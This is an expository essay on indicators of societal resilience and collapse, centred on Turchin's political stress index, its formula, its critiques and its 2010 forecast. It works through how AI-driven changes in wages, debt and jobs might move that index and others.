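# Indicators of societal resilience and how advanced AI might move them

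## Resilience, collapse and what makes an indicator reliable

Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks while keeping its essential functions. Shocks include droughts, wars, epidemics, banking panics and abrupt changes in technology. Nobody can measure resilience directly, so researchers look for indicators, measurable things that they take as signs of it. Historians and archaeologists have proposed some after studying how states and empires ended. Political scientists and economists have added others, and ecologists have contributed a few from work on lakes and fisheries. The candidates include the number of people competing for elite positions, the share of the public that trusts the government, the rising cost of elaborate institutions, and the time a society takes to recover from a bad year.

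Advanced AI could move many of these indicators by changing wages, public administration and how people get their news. It could also change the statistics while the conditions they measure stay mostly the same. The direction an indicator moves is worth knowing only if the indicator measures what it is supposed to, which depends on how it is defined and tested.

### Resilience

The standard official definition of resilience comes from disaster policy. The United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030*, which governments agreed to in 2015, defines it as the ability to resist, absorb, accommodate and recover from the effects of a hazard, with basic structures and functions preserved or restored. The current wording, in the glossary entry *Resilience* (2017) from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), adds the ability to adapt and transform. A town that rebuilds the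 same sea wall after every flood is recovering. If it moves its houses uphill instead, it is adapting, but it would score poorly on a measure that only timed the return to normal.

Engineers and ecologists had long disagreed about what resilience means. Graveline and Germain (2022) compare their definitions in *Disaster Risk Resilience*. In engineering, resilience is a system's ability to bend without breaking and how quickly it recovers. The ecologist C. S. Holling, writing in 1973, used the word for persistence, meaning how much disturbance a system can absorb while the relationships inside it stay the same. A system can be resilient by one definition and not the other. For example, a marble in a steep but shallow cup settles quickly after a nudge, but a modest knock sends it onto the floor.

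*Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* (Kovalenko and Sornette, 2012) reduces the response to a single large shock to four numbers: how far output or wealth falls, how long it takes to reach the bottom, what level it recovers to, and how long the recovery takes. Suppose two economies both start at 100. One drops to 60 within a year and is back at 100 three years later. The other slips to 85 and stays there. The second resisted better but recovered worse, so nobody can rank the two without first deciding how much weight to give resistance and recovery. The four numbers also depend on the shock's strength and duration, so a society has no single resilience score that holds for every shock.

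Stability, wealth and preparedness all overlap with resilience, but each can be a misleading indicator of it. A stable country may simply not have faced a shock recently. Wealth helps in a crisis if people can turn it into food, repairs and wages. Preparedness covers the shocks that planners anticipated.

Coastal building has made Florida both richer and more exposed. The state is rich, orderly by world standards and well practised at hurricanes, but *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (Steel, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) describes a property insurance market in serious trouble. Since Hurricane Andrew in 1992, Florida's population has grown by nearly 60%, with about 98% of that growth in coastal counties, while private insurers have repeatedly gone bankrupt or left. American banks typically require property insurance before they lend on a home. In 2018, real estate supplied 22%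 of Florida's GDP, and property taxes supplied about 30% of local government tax revenue. If insurance failed, the damage would spread to mortgages, house prices and the budgets that pay for rebuilding.

### Rival definitions of collapse

Collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of political organisation, social complexity or population. Authors differ widely on which of these losses count as collapse.

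The anthropologist Joseph Tainter's 1988 book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, still the usual starting point, defines collapse as a loss of complexity, meaning the specialised roles, organisations and rules that a society uses resources to maintain. Middleton (2017), in *Introducing Collapse*, quotes two further conditions. The society must have been at its level of complexity, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, and the loss must take no more than a few decades. On these grounds Tainter excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he treats as an unsuccessful attempt at empire building. The essay *How Civilizations Fall* objects that many of Tainter's own examples took centuries to collapse.

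Jared Diamond, whose 2005 bestseller *Collapse* brought the subject to a mass audience, put much more emphasis on population. He defined collapse as a drastic fall in population, complexity or both, over a considerable area and for a long time. *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse* (2025) defines it more narrowly as the loss of a viable population, but notes that archaeologists and historians usually mean the breakdown of institutions. Middleton reports that in practice they most often mean the fairly quick end of a state.

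*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) distinguishes state collapse, in which a government falls apart, from economic and population collapse. It reserves "societal collapse" for cases where all these structures collapse together, quickly and lastingly, and most states that ended did so without a collapse of this kind.

Steel and colleagues think that most of these definitions miss what is bad about collapse. Their best example is Byzantium, which in the seventh century slashed the size of its government and reorganised its economy around self-sufficient manors. Tainter credits this simplification with saving the empire, yet by his own definition it would seem to have collapsed. Steel and colleagues propose instead that a society collapses when it suffers a pervasive and hard-to-reverse loss of its capacity to meet its population's basic needs. By this definition, a society whose state has failed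 has not yet collapsed if local governments, firms or aid networks can still get people food, shelter and security.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) applies a similar idea to the whole world, defining civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain global civilisation. Many people might survive such a collapse. The paper treats recovery and duration separately, since a long collapse can still be recoverable. Even in a recoverable collapse, humanity could permanently lose control of its future.

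A more radical complaint is that many of the famous collapses never happened. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, is a collection of essays written largely in reply to Diamond. It re-examines the standard cases, including Easter Island, the Norse in Greenland and the lowland Maya, and finds that people moved, reorganised and carried their traditions into new forms. Middleton similarly argues that particular regimes fell, but that Roman, Maya and Puebloan civilisation all survive in altered form. The Greenland settlers seem to have left in good order, whereas Diamond had pictured them starving and slaughtering the last cattle.

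The objection is strong against stories in which a whole people vanishes. It is weaker as a general rule, because a culture can survive while its people suffer greatly. Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360, in a market town with coins, soldiers and bathhouses. By sixty, she would have been living in a country with no large towns and no currency. Over the same years, an aristocrat in southern France would have noticed little change except in who collected the taxes. "Transformation" seems a fair word for the aristocrat's experience, but it understates how much the woman lost.

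Evidence could settle some disputes about whether a society collapsed. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo point out in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* that both sides of the Maya dispute accept that the divine kings largely disappeared. They disagree about what happened to the missing population. Maya society collapsed if hunger, disease and war killed those people, but it adapted if they mostly left for better prospects.

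Whether an indicator correctly predicted a collapse depends on how collapse is defined. Suppose a measure rises when a state becomes too expensive to run, and it rises in Byzantium before the seventh century. It has correctly predicted a collapse under Tainter's definition, but has probably raised a false alarm under the basic-needs definition. A measure of overcrowding that peaked before the Black Death would do very well if collapse means population loss but poorly if it means the fall of states, since the medieval European states survived the plague. If collapse means simplification, it also includes the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century, which most people would celebrate.

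Cumming and Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, accept that whether a system has collapsed depends on the question being asked, so they ask the analyst to say first which actors, parts and relationships make the system what it is. Collapse then requires that the system lose this identity, that the loss be fast (within about 25 years for human societies), that substantial capital be lost, and that the consequences last longer than a generation. Detroit, which Cumming and Peterson list among events that others have labelled collapses, lost about 60% of its population in 60 years, which is far too slow to meet their speed condition. Steel and colleagues reply that a completed switch to renewable energy by 2050 would meet all four conditions, since oil companies and pipelines would vanish quickly and permanently. That is a fair objection to the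 definition, but the advice to define the system first still holds, because anyone who picks the definition after looking at the cases can nearly always find one that makes the indicator look reliable.

### Pressure, capacity and outcome

Indicators also differ in which part of a crisis they track. Kovalenko and Sornette separate stressors, the forces acting on a system, from stress, the system's internal reaction to them. For societies, it helps to go a little further and separate pressure, capacity and outcome. A drought is a pressure. Grain in the warehouses and officials able to distribute it are capacity. The outcome is how many people go hungry and for how long.

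Pressure on a society is often visible early, but measuring pressure alone is not enough to judge whether the society will withstand it. Capacity is harder to judge because it can look adequate until something tests it. Structural-demographic theory, which traces instability to falling popular well-being, competition among elites and a weakening state, combines pressures with a loss of capacity. Outcomes come closest to measuring resilience directly, but they can be observed only after a shock, too late to warn of it.

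Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, built an outcome measure for prehistory. They used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough index of population, and found 154 downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. Let *b* be the index at the start of a downturn, *x* its lowest point and *e* its value at the end. Then

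resistance = 1 − 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b*| + |*b* − *x*|)

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

"Resilience" here means recovery alone. A population index that falls from 100 to 50 and then rises to 90 scores about 0.33 for resistance and 0.67 for recovery. The median recovery score in the sample was 0.64.

Regions with more frequent downturns did better on both measures. A researcher who had counted past downturns as a sign of fragility would therefore have had the relationship backwards, at least over these timescales. Riris and colleagues suggest that populations learned to cope through repeated exposure. Part of the pattern may also arise because a region must recover from one downturn before it can have another, so faster recovery leaves time for more downturns. Riris and colleagues also warn against judging by short-term success. The Greenland Norse moved to a narrow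 marine diet, which protected them from crop failure but left them more vulnerable to the long cooling of the North Atlantic.

### Five tests of an indicator

An indicator can fail in several independent ways, and five questions catch most of them:

1. Does it measure what it claims to measure?
2. How noisy is it?
3. Did it predict anything in advance?
4. Does it carry over from premodern to modern societies?
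5. Can people game it?

Complexity is hard to measure. Cumming and Peterson leave it out of their definition of collapse because it is "an often unmeasurable attribute". Tainter also counts unequal access to resources as part of complexity, so a country that became more equal while keeping all its professions and institutions would score as less complex. Steel and colleagues find this hard to accept, and it does mean that a falling complexity score could be good news. The radiocarbon index has a milder version of this problem, since it tracks traces of human activity, which can decline even when the population doesn't.

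Noise is movement in an indicator that doesn't reflect a change in the society. A random survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so a fall in trust from 40% to 38% may be sampling error. Historical data are usually hard to interpret because there are few cases and their causes are unclear. In the Riris and colleagues sample, 65 of the 154 downturns had no clear cause, and chance could easily explain the apparent differences between climatic and cultural disturbances.

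Prediction is the hardest of the five. Fitting a measure to past crises proves little, because a researcher with a dozen data series and thirty cases can keep trying measures until one fits. The forecast has to be recorded before the event. Cumming and Peterson caution that researchers may not detect early warnings while a collapse is still avoidable, and that some kinds of collapse are unpredictable in principle.

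Then there is simple arithmetic, which is harsher than most people expect. Suppose that 2% of countries enter a crisis in a given year. Suppose also that a warning system is right for 80% of the crises and for 80% of the calm cases, which would be impressive. Over 1,000 country-years, meaning one country observed for one year, a thousand times over, the results look like this:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
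|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Calm | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 warnings, about 7.5%, come before a crisis. Calm years are so much more common than crises that even a modest error rate among them produces roughly twelve false alarms for every true one. Catching every crisis would raise that share only to about 9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 14%.

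Such a system is still useful. A warning raises the estimated risk from 2% to 7.5%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.5%. A warning might justify topping up a food reserve, but not suspending an election. Raw accuracy is a useless score here, because a forecaster who always predicted calm would be right in 98% of cases. It is also much easier to forecast a crisis within the next ten years than in a particular year. If the risk were an independent 2% each year, about 18% of countries would enter a crisis within a decade, and with the same 80% success rates, nearly half of the ten-year warnings would come true.

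Applying patterns from past collapses to modern states is partly guesswork. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) notes that Tainter worked from societies far smaller and simpler than the modern West, which depends on a globalised economy and on close diplomatic and commercial ties. Modern economies also depend on innovation, which by Tainter's account can delay the point where added complexity stops being worthwhile. It is unclear whether these differences make modern states more or less resilient, since trading partners can send help after a disaster but can also pass on their own failures. The premodern cases also differ from one another. Middleton finds empires, single villages and whole culture zones in the same comparative lists, and doubts that one cause could explain them all.

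Gaming becomes a problem once an indicator affects decisions. A finance ministry that knows lenders watch the deficit can shift borrowing to a public company whose debts the official figure excludes. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. A published ranking of current governments is far more exposed to gaming than ancient Babylonian grain prices, which nobody could have manipulated to influence a modern index.

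### Condition, reading and link

AI can affect an indicator by changing the real state of the society (the condition), the number used to measure that state (the reading), or the relation between that state and what happens later (the link).

Suppose a city's water utility uses AI to find leaks and reroute supplies after an earthquake, and taps run again in two days instead of ten. Recovery has improved, and any decent measure of it should show that.

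Suppose that AI programs posing as people fill in thousands of forms for an online opinion poll, and reported trust in the courts rises by eight points even though nobody's actual trust has changed. A researcher could catch this by running a face-to-face survey alongside the online one, which is straightforward but costs money.

A change in the link between an indicator and the outcome it predicts is harder to see. In a hypothetical country, distrust of the government has always led to tax evasion and then to fiscal crisis. The tax office then introduces AI that checks every return against bank and payroll records. People distrust the government as much as before, and surveys measure this correctly, but revenue holds up. Low trust no longer predicts a fiscal crisis, though it may still predict other kinds of trouble.

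Researchers could not detect that with a second survey. They would have to wait for crises to happen, or fail to happen, and crises are rare. With about 200 countries and a 2% annual rate, there would be around four a year. If AI cut the share of crises that a warning system catches from 80% to 50%, five years of records would show about ten correct warnings for twenty crises instead of sixteen. In that time, AI could also have changed the link again.

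## The political stress index

The political stress index (PSI) estimates how much pressure towards political violence has built up in a country by multiplying scores for popular distress, elite competition and state fiscal distress. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, used it in 2010 to forecast a decade of growing unrest in the United States and western Europe. Unrest did grow, and most other indicators of societal resilience have no such forecast made in public before the event. The index's inputs include wages, GDP, public debt and trust in government, all of which AI could change.

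### Slow pressures and sudden triggers

The index comes from structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone set out in his 1991 book *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*. His most detailed case was the English Civil War. England's population had grown strongly for a long time before the war. Too many people were looking for work, which held wages down and made employers and landowners richer. More families could then afford to compete for high office, but the number of offices did not keep up, and the crown's finances became fragile. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, finds a similar sequence before the American Civil War. Wages began to fall behind economic growth after about 1820, and the number of elites grew rapidly after 1840.

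Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly along a fault until a small slip releases it. In Tunisia, a fruit seller triggered the revolution by setting himself on fire. Nobody could have forecast that, but the theory's supporters think researchers can measure the pressure beforehand.

The theory can therefore suggest that a decade will be dangerous, but not that a government will fall in a particular month. It is also harder to refute, since a supporter can always explain a quiet decade by the lack of a trigger. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, make that explanation a little harder to use by arguing that the pressures themselves cause many of the triggers.

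### The formula

In Turchin's version, the index is

PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

The first score, mass mobilisation potential (MMP), represents popular distress:

MMP = (1/*w*) × (urban share of the population) × (share of the population aged 20 to 29)

Here *w* is the relative wage, a typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person. When wages grow more slowly than GDP per person, *w* falls and the score rises. *Structural-Demographic Theory*, an overview on Turchin's website, explains that he avoids the more familiar labour share of national income because it includes the pay of chief executives and corporate lawyers, who belong to the elite. The formula includes the urban share because people in cities find it easier to organise. It also includes the share of people in their twenties because large cohorts of that age crowd the job market and are unusually open to radical politics.

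Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) represents competition at the top:

EMP = (1/*ε*) × (*e*/*s*)

The elite's share of the population, however the elite is defined, is *e*. Government employees' share of the population, *s*, is a proxy for the supply of official posts. Average elite income divided by GDP per person is *ε*. The score rises if elite incomes fall relative to GDP per person, or if more elites compete for each post.

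Turchin does not take *ε* from tax records. He calculates it:

*ε* = (1 − *λw*)/*e*

where *λ* is the share of the population in work, roughly 0.5. Suppose that *w* is 1 and that elites are 10% of the population. Workers then receive half of GDP and the elites share the other half, so the average elite income is five times GDP per person. If elites doubled to 20%, their average income would halve. The number of people chasing each post would also double, so EMP would quadruple. Stachowiak and Pasek (2024), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, object that this amounts to counting elite numbers twice.

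Elite numbers change according to a second equation:

d*e*/d*t* = *μ*₀(*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*

The left-hand side is the yearly change in the elite's share of the population. When the relative wage is *w*₀, equal numbers of people enter and leave the elite. When it is lower, more people enter than leave, because low wages leave business owners a larger surplus. The constant *μ*₀ sets how fast the elite's share changes.

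The last score is state fiscal distress (SFD):

SFD = (government debt/GDP) × (1 − *T*)

where *T* is the share of people who trust the institutions of the state.

Turchin says that multiplying the three scores is an assumption, and he changed some of the forms Goldstone had used. Multiplication gives equal percentage changes in any term equal weight, so 10% more people in their twenties raises the index as much as 10% more debt. If any term drops to zero, so does the index. The United States paid off nearly all its federal debt in 1835, so with the debt term included, the index would have been close to zero that year regardless of wages.

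Turchin avoided this by holding the fiscal score constant in his study of the period, because he judged that the state's finances played little part in the crisis. That seems reasonable, but he already knew the outcome, and somebody forecasting a future crisis would have to guess which terms matter. With the fiscal score fixed, his index for the north-eastern states fell to a minimum around 1830, began to rise after 1840 and rose sharply in the 1850s. His index for the modern United States, which uses all three scores, starts rising after 1980 and climbs very quickly after 2000.

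The formula for *ε* also leaves out the government by assuming that elites receive everything workers do not. Turchin defended this simplification for the nineteenth century, when the American state took only a few percent of GDP, but wrote that the twentieth century needed a more elaborate version. The modern American index still uses the simple formula.

### A worked case with AI

Suppose that AI raises GDP per person by 20% and real wages by 5%. Population, government debt, trust and the number of official posts stay the same. Start with *w* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, and set each score to 1 at the start:

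| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative wage (*w*) | 1 | 0.875 | −12.5% |
| MMP | 1 | 1.143 | +14% |
| EMP | 1 | 0.889 | −11% |
| SFD | 1 | 0.833 | −17% |
| PSI | 1 | 0.847 | −15% |

The relative wage is now 1.05/1.20, or 0.875, so popular distress rises. Debt has not changed but GDP is larger, so fiscal distress falls. EMP also falls, because workers' share of GDP has dropped from half to about 44%. The same number of elites now share a larger surplus and, on this model, have less reason to compete.

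At first, the index falls by 15%. But the relative wage is now below 1, so elite numbers start to grow if *w*₀ is 1. EMP rises with the square of those numbers, so an increase of about 9% in the elite's share of the population would cancel the improvement.

Workers in this example are 5% better off, yet the index registers more popular distress. This is partly reasonable, because people compare their pay with the prosperity around them, and a 5% rise may feel like an insult in a country that is 20% richer. But the same calculation can make a slump look like an improvement. American real wages grew between 1929 and 1941, as prices fell, and the relative wage rose from about 1930. The wage term therefore improved during the Great Depression, even though about a quarter of the labour force had no job at the worst point.

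The trust term has a different problem. It changes little once trust is already low. If trust falls from 70% to 60%, distrust rises from 30% to 40%, and the index rises by a third. A fall from 20% to 10% halves the number of people who trust the state but raises the index by only 12.5%. Even a fall from 20% to zero would raise it by only 25%. So if AI damaged trust in a country where people already had little of it, the index would hardly rise.

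Turchin's model of American wages since 1927 suggests one way AI could produce such a gap between growth and pay. The model explains real wages by GDP per person, the ratio of labour demand to labour supply, and the real minimum wage, which is a proxy for politics and custom. On his estimates, a 20% rise in GDP per person raises wages by about 12% if nothing else changes. For wages to rise by only 5%, labour demand would also have to fall by nearly 4% relative to supply. He measures demand as the hours of work needed to produce the year's GDP, so AI would reduce demand whenever it made output per hour grow faster than GDP.

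The model fits the data closely, though Turchin chose its five-year delay so that predicted wages would level off when actual wages did. It assumes that the economy will respond to AI as it responded to earlier machinery.

### Elites that never existed

The worked case leaves out how long the extra 9% of elites would take to appear, which depends almost entirely on *μ*₀. Turchin has used a value of 0.002 for the nineteenth century and 0.1 for the twentieth. If elites start at 10% of the population, the stress index returns to its starting level after about thirty years with the smaller value and after seven months with the larger. If elite numbers instead start at an index value of 1, which is closer to how Turchin charts the twentieth century, the larger value gives six years.

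According to Turchin, *μ*₀ affects only the size of the swings in elite numbers, not their shape. Stachowiak and Pasek show that the size matters. In one of their comparisons, the elite's share of the population grows by 3% over 25 years with the smaller value of *μ*₀ and by 300% with the larger.

Stachowiak and Pasek also tried the index on Poland, which is a good test because Polish statistics allow a direct count of people in elite occupations from the 1990s onwards. The model's estimates are far from the count. If the model starts with elites at 10% of the population in 1990, their share falls to 2% by 2020. Starting the model in 1950 instead puts 93% of Poles in the elite by the 1990s. Nothing in the equation keeps the share between zero and 100%, so they suggest adding a factor that slows its growth near either limit.

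Even with these impossible elites, the index fits Polish history remarkably well. It rises sharply through the 1970s and 1980s and peaks as the communist regime falls apart. Stachowiak and Pasek left trust out because they had no reliable polls from the communist years. Over the whole period, popular distress hardly changed, debt rose about tenfold relative to GDP, and EMP rose almost 200-fold. The good fit therefore comes mainly from debt and from the nonexistent elites counted in EMP.

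They propose keeping the elite equation but reading it differently. Because *e* adds up each year's shortfall between pay and what people expect, it may actually measure accumulated resentment. I don't think one country's evidence is enough to accept this reading, but it would change what the index implies about AI. A gap between pay and growth would then become more dangerous the longer it lasted, whether or not anyone joined the elite.

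The Polish index is low for recent years, with or without the modelled elites, and Poland has had no revolt. But the index also drifts slightly downwards after 2010, a period of bitter polarisation and mass protests over abortion law. Poland had an unusually large number of people in their twenties around 2006, which is another warning sign, but no revolt followed. The country had joined the European Union in 2004, and many of these young people emigrated.

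### The 2010 forecast

In early 2010 the journal *Nature* asked scientists what they expected from the next decade. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) recalls that he already had a working model of the United States and that its results scared him. He sent in a short warning of "a period of growing instability in the United States and western Europe". *Nature* had no room for the details, and he published the model three years later.

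The forecast's main strength is that it went against the trend. Violent unrest in the large Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, and anyone who extrapolated from that would have predicted more calm.

Turchin and Korotayev checked the result in 2020, using data through 2018 from the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which has yearly figures for more than 200 countries. They counted anti-government demonstrations, which the archive defines as peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people, and riots, which involve more than 100 people and physical force. In the United States, both became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010. Britain followed the same pattern, and France, Italy and Spain broadly did too.

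However, the kind of unrest had changed. In the United States, riots dominated the peak of the late 1960s, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one. In Britain, riots were about twice as common as demonstrations in the early 1980s, but by the 2010s demonstrations were far more common. A tenfold rise in events therefore does not mean that danger rose tenfold, because peaceful demonstrations are a sign of some strain but may also be a sign that a country is coping with it rather well.

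The forecast specified the direction and decade of the change in unrest but not its size, and it was made when unrest was very low. Someone who expected unrest to return to its historical average would also have been right. So would someone who believed in a 50-year cycle of American violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Turchin and Korotayev accept that this cycle, which is not part of structural-demographic theory, was due to peak again around 2020.

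Only two of the five countries, the United States and Britain, had full models, so the five don't amount to five successes. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960* (Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2017), which contained the British model, appeared when most of the decade was over. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, but no one had calculated their stress. A shock that hit all five countries at once, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, could explain the pattern just as well.

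The event counts come largely from news archives, so they depend on what journalists cover. Turchin and Korotayev compared the American riot figures with a second database and found similar broad trends, but the comparison ends in 2010, when the forecast begins. Both databases also draw on the *New York Times* archives. AI could make such counts even harder to compare over time. Software that reads every local newspaper will find small demonstrations that earlier researchers missed, so recorded unrest would rise even if actual unrest stayed the same.

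The assessment also does not recalculate the index using wages and debts from 2012 to 2020. It shows the calculated index up to 2011 and only the forecast for the later years. It therefore shows that unrest rose, but not whether the pressures in the model caused the rise.

Turchin and Korotayev also did not test the forecast against another model. They contrast it with the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argued that violence had declined, but Pinker was writing about violence of every kind and had no rival index. A fair test would have compared PSI with other predictors, such as unemployment or the previous year's protests.

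One correct prediction is real evidence for the theory, but a reader who began with serious doubts should still have some. Suppose a rise in unrest was 90% likely under the theory, and a well-informed sceptic would have said 45%. The correct prediction then doubles the odds in the theory's favour.

Turchin and Korotayev rest their case mainly on history. They list about twenty cases that researchers have studied with the theory, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, and nearly all of them are crises. To learn how often the index raises a false alarm, researchers would also need to calculate it for many calm countries.

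### Forecasts for Japan, China and the United States

Orlandi and Turchin (2025) set up a better test in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*. They calculate a stress index for Japan from the 1990s to the present and project it to 2050 under several scenarios, with and without reforms. They have recorded their predictions and plan to check them after ten years. They also intend to compare the theory's causes of instability with those that other theories propose, which the 2020 assessment did not do.

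Japan is a difficult case for the index because government debt of more than twice GDP raises fiscal distress, while an ageing population with relatively few people in their twenties lowers popular distress. In *The Structural-Demographic State of Japan III* (2026), Turchin again uses the median wage divided by GDP per person to track the "wealth pump", his term for the flow of income from workers to elites. If the index rises and Japan stays calm, that will count against the theory, unless people attribute the calm to the lack of a trigger.

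Zeng, Blank and Schroeder (2025), a group at Oxford, argue in *Using AI to model future societal instability* that the main danger is instead a shrinking working-age population. Fewer workers pay taxes while more old people need pensions and medical care, and governments find it politically hard to raise taxes. They compare four countries. The share of people aged 15 to 64 falls by about 15 percentage points in China between 2010 and 2050, by at most four in the United States, and by about two in India and Sweden. They therefore expect a fiscal crisis in China, pressure for higher taxes in India, and relative stability in the United States and Sweden.

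They doubt that frustrated elites are so dangerous. Societies have long contained groups with high status and low pay, and in their view these groups have not caused political instability. They also describe populism as a gradual shift in politics, whereas Turchin sees it as a crisis.

Their own method is quite crude. They extend the last three years' balance of revenue and spending in a straight line to 2050, which shows no great change for any country, including China. They base their prediction of a Chinese crisis on their reasoning about demography, not on this projection. In December 2023 they also gave their data to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and received broadly similar forecasts. This adds little support, because Claude used the same figures and they had asked it to use the working-age population.

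China will not help much in deciding between the two theories because both predict trouble there. As Zeng and colleagues point out, Turchin's theory would do so because university education is spreading fast. The United States is a better test, since Turchin expects continuing turbulence while Zeng and colleagues think the country can probably manage. Even that comparison is imperfect, because they use "instability" to mean a major change of political direction, which is milder than the breakdown of a state.

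AI could upset their forecast more easily than his. If machines do much of the work, the economy need not shrink when the workforce does. Whether tax revenue falls depends on what governments tax.

### AI, public debt and taxes on work

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects generative AI to add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Axios in *Deficits to stay high, fiscal trajectory "not sustainable"* (2026). Even so, it projects that federal debt will rise from 100% of GDP to 120% by 2036, as the budget watchdog CRFB reports in *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

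Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, ask what a larger effect would do. Without it, debt reaches 175% of GDP in thirty years. They work through four scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities, and assume that Congress changes nothing:

| Extra productivity growth per year | Jobs | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, against 175% of GDP |
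|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | No losses | Everyone, in proportion | 39 points lower |
| 0.5 points | No losses | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
| 0.5 points | 2% fewer workers | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
| 1 point | 6% fewer workers | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49 points lower |

Inequality helps the budget in the second scenario because richer households pay higher average tax rates. The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth but no further improvement in the debt, because income from capital is taxed at a lower rate. Dynan and colleagues put that rate at about 15%, compared with 25.9% for the top fifth's income overall. If the gains had gone to both labour and capital, debt would have been 94 points lower.

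Much of the improvement may not be real. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP, and only two from revenue growing faster. Retired people would fall behind workers, and public services would shrink relative to private spending. Past governments have generally not let most of these ratios drift for long. Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told the news service The Center Square in July 2026 that he did not expect Congress to leave policy unchanged, though he would also assume a bigger boost from AI than CBO does.

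Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, which looks only ten years ahead. A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. But more than half of that gain could disappear as people live longer and draw more benefits, displaced workers need support, income shifts from wages to less heavily taxed capital, interest rates rise, and an AI arms race raises defence spending. Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026) argues that governments will have to move the main burden of taxation away from labour.

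The stress index would miss some of this because it includes the size of the debt but not the interest, which a government has to pay each year. Axios reports that CBO projects interest payments of $2.1 trillion in 2035, or 4.6% of GDP. Faster growth tends to raise interest rates, so if AI speeds up growth, it could lower the ratio of debt to GDP while raising the interest on each dollar of debt.

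The index handles unemployment even worse. In the fourth scenario, GDP ends up 35% higher and the wages of people who keep their jobs don't rise at all. Starting again from *w* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, with trust and elite numbers held fixed, popular distress is 35% higher than in the same year without the extra AI growth. But elite competition is about 21% lower and fiscal distress 28% lower, so the index as a whole is 23% lower. Including the lost jobs, which that calculation ignores, brings the index down slightly further, to 25% lower, because the number of workers enters the formula only through *ε*, and elites have more to share when there are fewer people to pay.

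## Elite overproduction

Elite overproduction means that more people hold or seek elite positions than there are positions. It can happen when a country trains more lawyers, for example, or creates fewer jobs for the lawyers it already has. Calculating the stress index requires a count of elites, and much of the criticism of Turchin's theory is about whom he counts.

In his 2023 book *End Times*, Turchin defines elites by the power they hold, which can come from force, wealth, administrative office or persuasion. A general, a billionaire, a central banker and a columnist with a large readership can therefore all belong to the elite. Aspirants are harder to define. A law student probably qualifies and a teenager who daydreams about being president probably doesn't, but the theory has no clear cutoff between them.

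### From Tocqueville to the Korean law schools

The idea of elite overproduction is much older than the term. Alexis de Tocqueville, writing about the French Revolution in the 1850s, noticed that revolutions often come after conditions have improved. People whose lives are getting better ask for more, and the government can't keep up.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington applied this to education in his 1968 book *Political Order in Changing Societies*. Yascha Mounk's essay *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, published in Persuasion, retells Huntington's argument. Western Europe took centuries to teach half its people to read, so there was time for suitable jobs to develop. In South Korea, literacy rose from 22% in 1945 to 88% in 1970, and the number of university graduates multiplied while most jobs were still in farming and manufacturing. Huntington reported that in 1960 Korean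 law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. That April, student protests brought down President Syngman Rhee, though the immediate cause was a rigged election.

Late imperial China had a similar surplus for much longer. Its examinations produced far more men trained in the Confucian classics than the government had offices for. The historian Mintz (2026), in *Elite Overproduction and the Future of the Humanities*, describes how the system coped: candidates who passed only the lower levels still gained gentry status, and many earned a living as tutors, clerks or secretaries. Hong Xiuquan found no such place. He failed the examinations repeatedly and went on to lead the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed an estimated twenty million people.

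Mintz concludes that surpluses of educated people are normal and that their effect depends on whether institutions can use them. If he is right, the ratio of aspirants to elite posts will overstate the danger in any country with plenty of respectable alternatives to those posts.

### Why failed lawyers worry theorists more than hungry farmers

Huntington thought education made discontent more dangerous. In his scheme, alienated university graduates "prepare revolutions", alienated secondary-school graduates plan coups, and people who left after primary school cause more frequent but less serious unrest.

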